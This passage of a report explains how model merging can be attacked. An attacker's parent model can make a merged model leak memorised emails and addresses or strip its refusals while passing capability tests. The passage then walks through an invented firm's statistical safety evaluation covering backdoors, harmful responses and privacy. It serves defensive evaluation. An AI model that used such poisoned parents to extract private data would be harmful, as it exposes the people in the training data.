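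The researchers tested four models with two to four billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen families. They used three datasets to measure recovery of personal details and another three to measure membership inference. They gave both parent models a coefficient of 0.5 in the merge. The table gives the share of details recovered before and after merging, averaged here over the four models.

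| Query | Enron emails | Court cases | AI4Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that precedes the detail | 15.2% → 9.3% | 10.5% → 5.5% | 3.8% → 1.5% |
| General request to fill the gap | 2.8% → 5.6% | 1.5% → 3.4% | 3.8% → 3.1% |
| Attacker's prepared query | 2.7% → 25.8% | 1.6% → 13.7% | 2.6% → 5.5% |

In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the first query became less effective and the attacker's query became more effective. Guo and colleagues attribute the first query's decline to the changed weights, which alter the model's next-token predictions. This fits the fading that Zaman and colleagues found. The general request also became more effective on two of the datasets, perhaps because it resembles the attacker's query.

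#### How large the increase is

The size of the increase depends on which queries are compared. On Enron emails with the Llama model, recovery with the attacker's query rose from 3.3% before the merge to 27.4% after it, an increase of 24.1 percentage points. But an attacker facing the unmerged model would have used the preceding-text query, which recovered 17.4%. Recovery with the strongest query at each stage therefore rose by 10.0 points.

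The first figure measures how well the attacker's preparation worked, and the second is closer to the extra risk for the people whose emails were in the data. The second is sometimes tiny, as for Gemma on AI4Privacy, where the strongest query recovered 7.5% before the merge and 7.6% after. The two queries also differ in what the attacker must already know, because the prepared one supplies the text on both sides of the gap and the type of detail that is missing.

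Guo and colleagues report in their abstract that leakage of personal details rose by 3.9% on average, but they never explain what this figure compares, and none of the obvious calculations from their results gives 3.9. Across all models and datasets, the average rise is 12.7 points for the attacker's query, 4.9 points between the strongest queries before and after merging, and 3.2 points if all three queries count equally. The abstract's other figure, a 17.4% rise in membership leakage, is close to the average rise of about 17 points in AUC for the attacker's query. The two averages therefore seem to come from different kinds of comparison, so it is better to cite the individual results.

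#### What the controls rule out

As a control, the researchers merged the private Llama model with an ordinary specialist and ran the attacker's query. It recovered 3.0% of the Enron details, about the same as the 3.3% before merging. Merging with ordinary parents made no real difference for the other three models either. The increase therefore came from something in the attacker's parent rather than from merging alone.

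Testing the merged model's abilities would not have revealed the attack. The Llama merge with the disguised version of the attacker's parent model answered 47.8% of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 44.5% for the merge with an ordinary specialist. The attacker's query still recovered 26.6% of the Enron details from the merge with the disguised parent.

There is no control merge for the preceding-text query, so its fall from 17.4% to 10.9% on Enron emails with Llama might be larger or smaller with an ordinary parent. There is also no merge whose private parent was never trained on the tested records, which would give a baseline for how often they can be guessed.

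The missing baseline matters because the researchers split each dataset evenly between the victim and the attacker. The attacker's parent had therefore trained on half of the processed Enron emails, and the same people, cities and companies probably appear in both halves. Locations were the easiest details for the attack to recover from both the Enron emails and the court cases. Some of the 27.4% could therefore come from the attacker's half of the emails rather than the victim's, but the results don't show how much.

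#### Membership survives the merge

Guo and colleagues tested membership inference with a simple form of LiRA that uses a single reference model. Its AUC averaged 0.76 both before and after merging, and changed by no more than 0.014 for any combination of model and dataset.

Merging thus reduced the recovery of private details by almost half when the model was prompted with the text preceding them, but it remained about as easy to detect whether a text was in the training data. The two results come from different datasets, but both could occur if merging weakens the signal from every text by a similar proportion. Training texts would then still rank above other texts, even when the model can no longer produce the private details.

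Merging in the attacker's parent model also let website visitors, who see only the model's text output, detect whether a text was in the training data. Before the merge, asking the model whether it had trained on a text worked no better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.50. After the merge, the average was 0.67, and for Llama on one dataset it reached 0.80, slightly above LiRA. AUC rose much less for Phi and Qwen than for Llama and Gemma.

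### Private data protected only by refusals

Guo and colleagues did not specifically train their private parent to withhold personal details, but Lu and colleagues did. They made each victim model memorise its 200 email addresses, then trained it to refuse requests for them. The attacker's parent had learned to start answering such requests instead of refusing, and its training for the attack contained none of the victims' addresses. Its merging coefficient was only 0.2 in the main experiments.

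The results below are for SLERP merges with five victim models. Lu and colleagues taught the refusals using DPO and KTO, two methods of training a model to prefer some answers to others.

| Victim model | Enron, before merging (DPO / KTO) | Enron, after merging (DPO / KTO) | Invented records, after merging (DPO / KTO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% / 0% | 76.0% / 70.0% | 17.5% / 27.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0% / 0% | 76.0% / 65.0% | 35.0% / 67.0% |
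| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B | 0% / 0% | 76.0% / 41.5% | 59.0% / 34.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.0% / 0% | 76.0% / 54.0% | 12.5% / 32.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% / 2.5% | 76.0% / 70.0% | 88.5% / 68.0% |

The rates were near zero before merging because refusal training had taught the models not to reveal the addresses, which they still had memorized. Merging undid much of that training but left most of the memorized data in place. Every one of these parent models would have passed a privacy test that used only direct requests for the data.

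With DPO, all five models leaked exactly 76.0% of the Enron addresses (152 out of 200). If each address leaked independently with a probability of 76%, the counts would typically vary by about six between models. The identical counts suggest that the experiment itself capped the score. For example, 48 of the records might have been impossible to score as correct, whatever the model produced. This is an inference, and Lu and colleagues do not discuss the repetition. If it is right, the attack recovered nearly everything it could have, and the 76% is weak evidence of how the models differ. The attack isn't generally limited to 76%, since Mistral leaked 88.5% of the invented records.

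The invented records also settle whether correct answers are memorised, which Guo and colleagues' results leave open. Each invented email address combines a name with four to six random digits, so it works much like a canary, and a model that gives the correct address has almost certainly memorised it.

#### The missing control merge

Lu and colleagues did not report a merge with an ordinary model in place of the attacker's, so it is unclear how much of the leakage came from the attacker's training and how much any merge that weakened refusals would have caused. An ordinary merge could plausibly cause some of it. When Hu and colleagues mixed 10% of a base model into its instruction-tuned version, most or all of the improvement in toxicity scores from instruction tuning disappeared, although they did not test refusals.

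In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the attacker's parent on questions about 200 other people, so that it had never encountered the victims' names. Recovery of street addresses from Llama 2 fell only slightly, from 73.5% to 70.5%, and recovery of email addresses rose from 17.0% to 36.0%. The attack evidently depends on a general tendency to answer questions about personal details rather than on particular names. A parent could have this tendency without anyone intending harm, for example because its developer had removed all its refusals.

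### How the merging coefficients change leakage

Raising the coefficient of the attacker's parent weakens the merged model's refusals, which increases leakage. It also usually leaves a smaller coefficient for the private parent, so the merged model retains fewer private records, which reduces leakage. For example, a merged model that answers half of the questions and retains 90% of the records would reveal 45% of them. With a somewhat larger coefficient for the attacker's parent, it might answer 80% and retain 80%, revealing 64%. A further increase might make it answer 95% but retain only 55%, revealing about 52%.

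Lu and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the coefficients for a Qwen model with invented records. In the last two rows, they added the base model as a third parent.

| Private parent | Attacker's parent | Base model | Street addresses | Email addresses | Bitcoin addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | none | 47.5% | 35.0% | 33.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | none | 65.0% | 53.5% | 16.5% |
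| 0.70 | 0.30 | none | 55.0% | 36.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 35.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 49.5% | 36.0% | 0% |

For street addresses, the rise in recovery from 47.5% to 65.0% is too large to be chance if each test used 200 records, but the fall to 55.0% is only just large enough to be convincing. The evidence that memorization weakens is much stronger for Bitcoin addresses, where recovery fell from 33.5% to 2.0% as the private parent's coefficient dropped from 0.80 to 0.70. Bitcoin addresses are long strings of random letters and digits, while a street address is made of ordinary words and a short number, so a model that remembers it less well has fewer chances to make a mistake.

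The merges with three parents help separate the two effects because the private parent's coefficient stays fixed while the attacker's changes. With the private parent at 0.80, halving the attacker's coefficient from 0.20 to 0.10 cut recovery of email addresses from 35.0% to 12.5%. The memory was equally strong in both merges, so the remaining refusals probably caused the drop. With the private parent at 0.70, halving the attacker's coefficient from 0.30 to 0.15 did not change recovery of email addresses, which suggests that weak memory was then the main limit on recovery. The experiments lack a control merge in which the base model replaces the attacker.

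The paper by Lu and colleagues describes the same two failures. The merged models sometimes refused to answer when the attacker's coefficient was low, and made up personal details when it was high. Lu and colleagues estimate that the attack stops working when the coefficient is below about 0.05 or above about 0.4. A tester can distinguish the two failures by counting refusals, wrong answers and correct answers separately. A merge with many refusals may still contain the data and could reveal it after a small change in the coefficients, while one that answers but gets the details wrong has probably lost much of it.

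These limits do not apply to every attack. Guo and colleagues gave the attacker's parent a coefficient of 0.5 and still recovered over a quarter of the Enron details on average. Their private parents had not learned to refuse, and their attacker supplied the surrounding text, which may help recover details that the merged model remembers less well. In their tests, the attacker's query was more effective with TIES than with weighted averaging for all four models on all three sets of personal details, so switching to TIES to preserve more of each parent's ability could also preserve more of the attack.

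### What this means for ordinary merges

When nobody has tampered with the parent models, the available evidence suggests that merging makes it harder to recover records that only one parent was trained on. Zaman and colleagues found weaker memorisation in ordinary merges, and the attacker's query had no advantage in Guo and colleagues' control merges. But none of the three merging studies measured the most relevant quantity, which is how many personal details a standard query recovers from a large private model before and after an ordinary merge.

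Ordinary merging is more likely to expose data when the private parent has memorised it and only refusals keep it from coming out. The data then stays hidden only if merging weakens the memory faster than it weakens the refusals. In Lu and colleagues' attacks, the memory was often still strong enough to leak when the private parent had a coefficient of 0.7 to 0.8. Merging with a harmless parent that refuses less often could also expose the data, though these experiments do not establish this.

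The reported rates can't be used to estimate how many customers or employees a real merge would expose, because the researchers made their models memorise the data. Lu and colleagues trained theirs for eight passes through a small dataset, in which several questions asked for the same detail. Guo and colleagues trained for five passes. Zaman and colleagues' models had overfitted so badly that they predicted new text worse than the base model did.

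An ordinary private parent may have memorised much less. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 customer records and the model memorises 1% of them. An attack that recovers 76% of memorised records would then expose about 76 customers, compared with 7,600 if the model had memorised every record. The company could plant canaries in its data before fine-tuning, test how many the private parent memorised, and then measure how many the merged model still reveals.

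## How should one merged model be tested from start to finish?

Suppose a firm that sells kitchen equipment online has fine-tuned a support model on its customers' emails. The model writes good replies but makes mistakes with refunds and instalments, so the firm wants to merge it with a mathematics model downloaded from a supplier it doesn't know. Both models were fine-tuned from the same base model. Customers will use the merged model through a chat window and see only its text. The firm and all its results are invented, but the statistical methods apply to any merge.

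### Goals and tests

The firm writes its goals before making any merges. Each goal requires 95% confidence.

| Measure | Goal | Test | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response rate | Below 5%, and no more than one percentage point above the safer parent | 520 plain harmful requests, one response each | Both parents, on the same requests |
| Backdoor attack success rate (ASR) | Below 1% for every trigger tried | Ten likely triggers, each added to 520 support questions and 520 mathematics questions | The same questions without the trigger; a control merge |
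| Privacy leakage | Below 1% of customers' phone numbers recovered exactly | Direct requests for 1,000 customers' numbers, ten attempts each | The support parent; a control merge; a merge made without these customers' records |

In the backdoor test, an attack succeeds if the answer contains a link to an outside website. A supplier could profit from such a link without knowing who will use the model, and a program can detect it without a judge. A backdoor that turns off refusals would need its own test.

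The firm also decides to release the merge only if it passes on all three measures, and not to count an inconclusive result as a pass. Fixing the plan before collecting data is called preregistration, which NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as best practice. NAAIMES is an international network of nine countries and the European Union that works on methods for evaluating AI.

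### Choosing among candidate merges

The firm makes ten candidates, using plain addition and TIES with five coefficients each. If it tested each one on 100 harmful requests and released the one with the fewest harmful responses, the winner's score would be misleading.

Suppose ten candidates each have a true harmful response rate of 3%. The chance that a given candidate gives no harmful responses to 100 requests is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. If each candidate is tested on its own independent set of requests, the chance that at least one of the ten gives no harmful responses is 1 − (1 − 0.048)^10, or about 39%. On average, the candidate with the lowest measured rate would score about 0.7%, although it is no safer than the others.

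For a merge chosen in advance, a perfect score on 100 requests would be good evidence that its failure rate is below 3%. Choosing the best of ten merges raises the chance of being wrong from about 5% to 39%. Testing all the candidates on the same requests would usually reduce this chance, because similar merges tend to fail on the same requests, but the winner's score would still be too good on average.

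Testers should choose the merge with one set of requests and test it with another. NAAIMES calls failure to separate the two sets "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in eliciting a model's abilities. Its guidance mainly covers tests of ability and excludes refusal testing, but the same reasoning applies to refusal testing too. As a starting point, the guidance suggests two to five items for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

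Those proportions would leave too few requests for the firm's final test. The firm has 820 harmful requests after removing near-duplicates, so a quarter would be 205. Even if the model gave no harmful responses to those 205, its true rate of harmful responses could be nearly 1.5%. The firm instead uses 300 requests to choose a merge and keeps 520 for the final test. It also uses separate customers and questions for the two stages of the privacy and backdoor tests.

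The selection results can't reliably rank the candidates either. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about two pairs would appear to differ even if all ten were equally safe. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public comparison of nine models on MMLU. After correction for the 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Testers who need a ranking can use the method in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), which compares many models or settings on the same questions.

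The firm only needs a merge that meets its goals, so it picks a TIES merge with a coefficient of 0.4 for the mathematics model and runs the final test once. If it later changed the merge because of the result and tested again on the same 520 requests, those requests would become part of the selection set.

### What a result of zero means

None of the ten triggers produced an outside link in either set of 520 questions, so the measured ASR is zero. The usual formula for the standard error, which measures how much a result varies by chance, is:

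standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of inputs)

If the measured rate is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn about this failure in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The standard error formula can also understate the uncertainty when the rate isn't zero. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals, which standard software can calculate, or Bayesian ones.

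If none of 520 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true ASR is about 3/520, or 0.6%. This is because the chance of no successes at a true ASR of r is (1 − r)^520, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.6%. The same limit would apply to a merge that gave no harmful responses to 520 harmful requests.

*DiffSafeMerge* (2026), a study of backdoors in merged image generators, reports zero results this way, with upper limits of 0.125% for no successes in 3,072 attempts and 0.498% for none in 768. The shortcut would give about 0.10% and 0.39%. The limits differ because the study used 95% Wilson intervals, which leave a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For the firm's test, the Wilson limit is 0.73%, which also meets the goal.

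The upper limit should be calculated separately for each trigger, because a backdoor may respond to only one. The firm tried each trigger only 520 times on each kind of question, so it would be wrong to combine all ten into 10,400 attempts and claim an upper limit of 0.03%. The limit for each trigger needs no correction for the number of triggers, because the merge passes only if it passes the test for every trigger.

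The firm tested the triggers on both kinds of question because a backdoor can spread to other tasks in a merge, as Zhu and colleagues also found.

The merge passes the backdoor test, though only for these ten triggers and this outcome.

### Comparing two models on the same requests

The support parent gave harmful responses to 10 of the 520 requests (1.9%), the mathematics parent to 41 (7.9%) and the merge to 20 (3.8%). The upper confidence limit for the merge's rate is about 5.5%, so the firm has not shown that the merge's rate is below 5%.

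The merge gave twice as many harmful responses as the support parent, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. To see whether this could be chance, a tester might combine the two standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √(parent's standard error² + merge's standard error²)

This gives about 1.04 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 times that, or −0.1 to 4.0 points. Because the interval includes zero, the increase could be due to chance.

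However, this calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different requests. A paired test uses the fact that they answered the same ones:

| | Merge harmful | Merge not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent harmful** | 6 | 4 |
| **Parent not harmful** | 14 | 496 |

The 502 requests on which the models agree do not show which is safer. Of the other 18, the parent alone failed on four and the merge alone failed on 14. If the models were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed on any of these 18 requests, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03). The paired 95% interval for the increase in failure rate is about 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, so the merge is probably less safe than the support parent.

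*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that pairing, which compares two models question by question, gives a more precise result without requiring more questions. Precision improves when the two models tend to find the same questions easy or hard, which is likely for a merge and its parent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. With pairing and an average over many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points is enough.

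The firm's goal allows an increase of up to one point. The interval includes increases both below and above one point, so the result is inconclusive despite the p-value of 0.03.

#### Planning a large enough test

The firm could have predicted this. Suppose the merge were exactly as safe as the support parent, and their results differed on about 3.5% of requests, as they did here. With 520 requests, the firm would have had about a one-in-three chance of showing that the increase was below one point. For an 80% chance, it would have needed about 2,100 requests. Both Miller and NAAIMES recommend doing this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before the test.

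Getting several responses to each request can also make the results more precise. In Miller's example, in which questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two responses per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of responses can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the choice of questions also adds uncertainty. The tester must average the responses to each request before calculating the standard error, because four responses to each of 520 requests are not equivalent to responses to 2,080 independent requests.

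Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute. Miller warns that it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

#### Requests that are not independent

The calculations so far assume that each request is a separate piece of evidence. If the firm had translated 130 requests into four languages to get 520, and the merged model always responded the same way to all four versions, the firm would have only 130 pieces of evidence. The upper limit for a perfect score would then be 2.3% instead of 0.6%.

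Real translations fall between these extremes. Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.9 times the simple one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times the simple one. A tester can correct for this with clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group.

#### Checking the testing procedure

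The firm also runs the support parent through the whole test a second time. Any difference between the two runs must come from randomness in the responses or the judge, so it indicates roughly how much of the merge's result could be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar "null test" and paired comparisons, and fixes limits on acceptable differences in advance. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the correct ones 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. If the firm's standard errors were too small by that much, the corrected paired interval would include zero.

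An imperfect judge adds another source of error. A tester can correct the measured rate and can also change the pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a labelled sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong, then sets the pass mark to limit the risk of certifying a model whose true failure rate is too high. In the firm's case, people labelled every response to the 520 requests, which is practical for a test of this size.

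### A clear failure on privacy

| Model | Phone numbers recovered, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Support parent | 3 |
| Merge | 31 |
| Control merge, with a different mathematics model | 29 |
| Merge made without these customers' records | 0 |

The merged model revealed 3.1% of the phone numbers, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 4.4%. The whole interval is above the 1% limit, so the model fails. The firm chose the 1,000 customers at random from 40,000, so making the same requests about all 40,000 would probably expose the phone numbers of between 900 and 1,750 people.

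Without the customers' records, the merge recovered no numbers, so the leaked phone numbers were memorised rather than guessed. The control merge leaked about as much as the planned one, which suggests that replacing the downloaded model with another mathematics model would not help. The support parent had refused 96% of the requests for phone numbers, but the merge refused only 41%. The parent had therefore probably memorised the numbers too, but its refusals hid them, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments. The firm should remove the numbers from the emails and retrain the support model.

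### The release decision

| Measure | Result | 95% limits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor ASR | 0% for every trigger | At most 0.6% for each | Pass |
| Harmful response rate | 3.8%, up 1.9 points from the support parent | At most 5.5%; increase of 0.3 to 3.5 points | Inconclusive |
| Privacy leakage | 3.1% | 2.2% to 4.4% | Fail |

The firm does not release the merge. The privacy failure alone would have been enough to prevent release, as would the harmful response result under the rule the firm set in advance.

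Retraining the support model will change its weights, so the next merge will be a new model. The firm has to repeat all three tests, including the backdoor test that this merge passed, and this time it plans for about 2,100 new harmful requests. It should not keep adding requests to the old test until the result looks good, because repeated checking makes a pass by chance more likely.

### Repeating the test with other settings

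The firm should test nearby coefficients and at least one other merging method on all three measures, because a result for one merge does not show how much the model's safety depends on the settings. If the harmful response rate is 3.8% at a coefficient of 0.4 but 10% at 0.5, a small change to the settings could make the model much less safe. A backdoor might appear only at a higher coefficient, and a setting that reduces leakage may increase harmful responses.

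Random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, matter at several stages. With a different seed, fine-tuning a parent gives different weights, DARE drops different entries, and the finished model gives different answers at temperatures above zero. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Someone comparing two merging methods with one seed each could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the method.

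Repeated runs on the same requests measure only part of the uncertainty. At zero temperature, a model might give nearly the same result five times, but a different set of requests could give a different rate. For this reason, Wang criticises studies that report only the variation between runs. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population need a wider interval, but they are usually more relevant to a release decision because customers will send requests beyond the 520 tested.

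Whether to report the average or the worst result depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know whether a merging method usually preserves refusals should report the average and spread over parent models and seeds. A firm releasing one merged model needs the result for that model. If it plans to make a new merge every month with the same recipe, it also needs to know how bad the worst merges could be.

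For attacks, the worst case usually matters more than the average because an attacker can choose it. In *DiffSafeMerge*, when models were merged without the new defence, no attacks succeeded in 10 of 14 cases and 0.2% succeeded in another, but 48% to 100% succeeded in the remaining three. An average across all 14 would hide how often attacks succeeded in those three.

The worst result from a set of merges can also overstate the risk. If ten merges all have a true failure rate of 3% and each is tested on 100 fresh requests, the worst will show a rate of about 6% on average. The tester should therefore retest the worst merge on new requests before concluding that its settings are dangerous.

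### Why the measures should not be combined into one score

A single safety score would make it easier to rank merges. The firm could subtract each rate from 100% and average the results, which gives its merge 97.7%. But another merge could get the same score with very different problems:

| | Harmful response rate | Backdoor ASR | Privacy leakage | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's merge | 3.8% | 0% | 3.1% | 97.7% |
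| Another merge | 0.5% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 97.7% |

The firm's merge needs a support model trained without phone numbers, while the other merge needs a different mathematics model. Averaging also treats one percentage point of each measure as equally bad. A 1% leakage rate could expose 400 of the firm's customers, while a 1% ASR might harm nobody until the attacker uses the trigger, and then harm many people. Changing the weights would not solve this, because a good result on one measure could still offset a failure on another.

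Even a single measure can give different results depending on the judge and the set of requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that changing either one could change the conclusion about how fine-tuning had affected a model's safety.

The final test should report each safety measure separately. An automatic search through hundreds of merges may still need one number to rank them. It can first reject any merge that fails a safety limit and then rank the rest by ability.

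### What to report and when to test again

For another team to reproduce the result, the firm's report should state:

- the threat model, the safety goals and the release rule, with the date when the firm fixed them;
- the exact versions and file hashes of the base model, the parents and the merge, with the merging tool, method, coefficients, other settings and seeds;
- the system prompt, chat template, temperature, length limit, number of responses per input, numerical precision and software used to run the model;
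- the source and number of requests, triggers and private records, how the firm removed duplicates, and which items it used for selection and for the final test;
- the judge's version and instructions, and its error rates against human labels;
- how the firm made each comparison model;
- the counts behind every percentage, the paired results, and the method used for each interval, including any correction for related questions;
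- how many merges the firm tried, with the results of those it rejected, and whether each reported figure is an average, a worst case or the result for one file.

The firm should also keep every prompt, response and judge's decision, as NAAIMES recommends. It should restrict access to the privacy logs, since they contain real phone numbers.

Any new merge or further fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model needs to be tested again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes through the fine-tuning data and then less common, so a result from one stage of training may not hold at the next. They also found that models fine-tuned to give one-word or multiple-choice answers sometimes answered harmful questions the same way, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Testers should therefore read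 a sample of responses before deciding that fine-tuning has made a merge dangerous.

Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, also requires a new test. Fraser and colleagues cite research suggesting that 2-bit versions of models are more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit ones. NAAIMES warns that companies hosting models may use quantisation or a faulty chat template in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. The firm should therefore test the model as customers will receive it, and run the original on the same inputs for a paired comparison.
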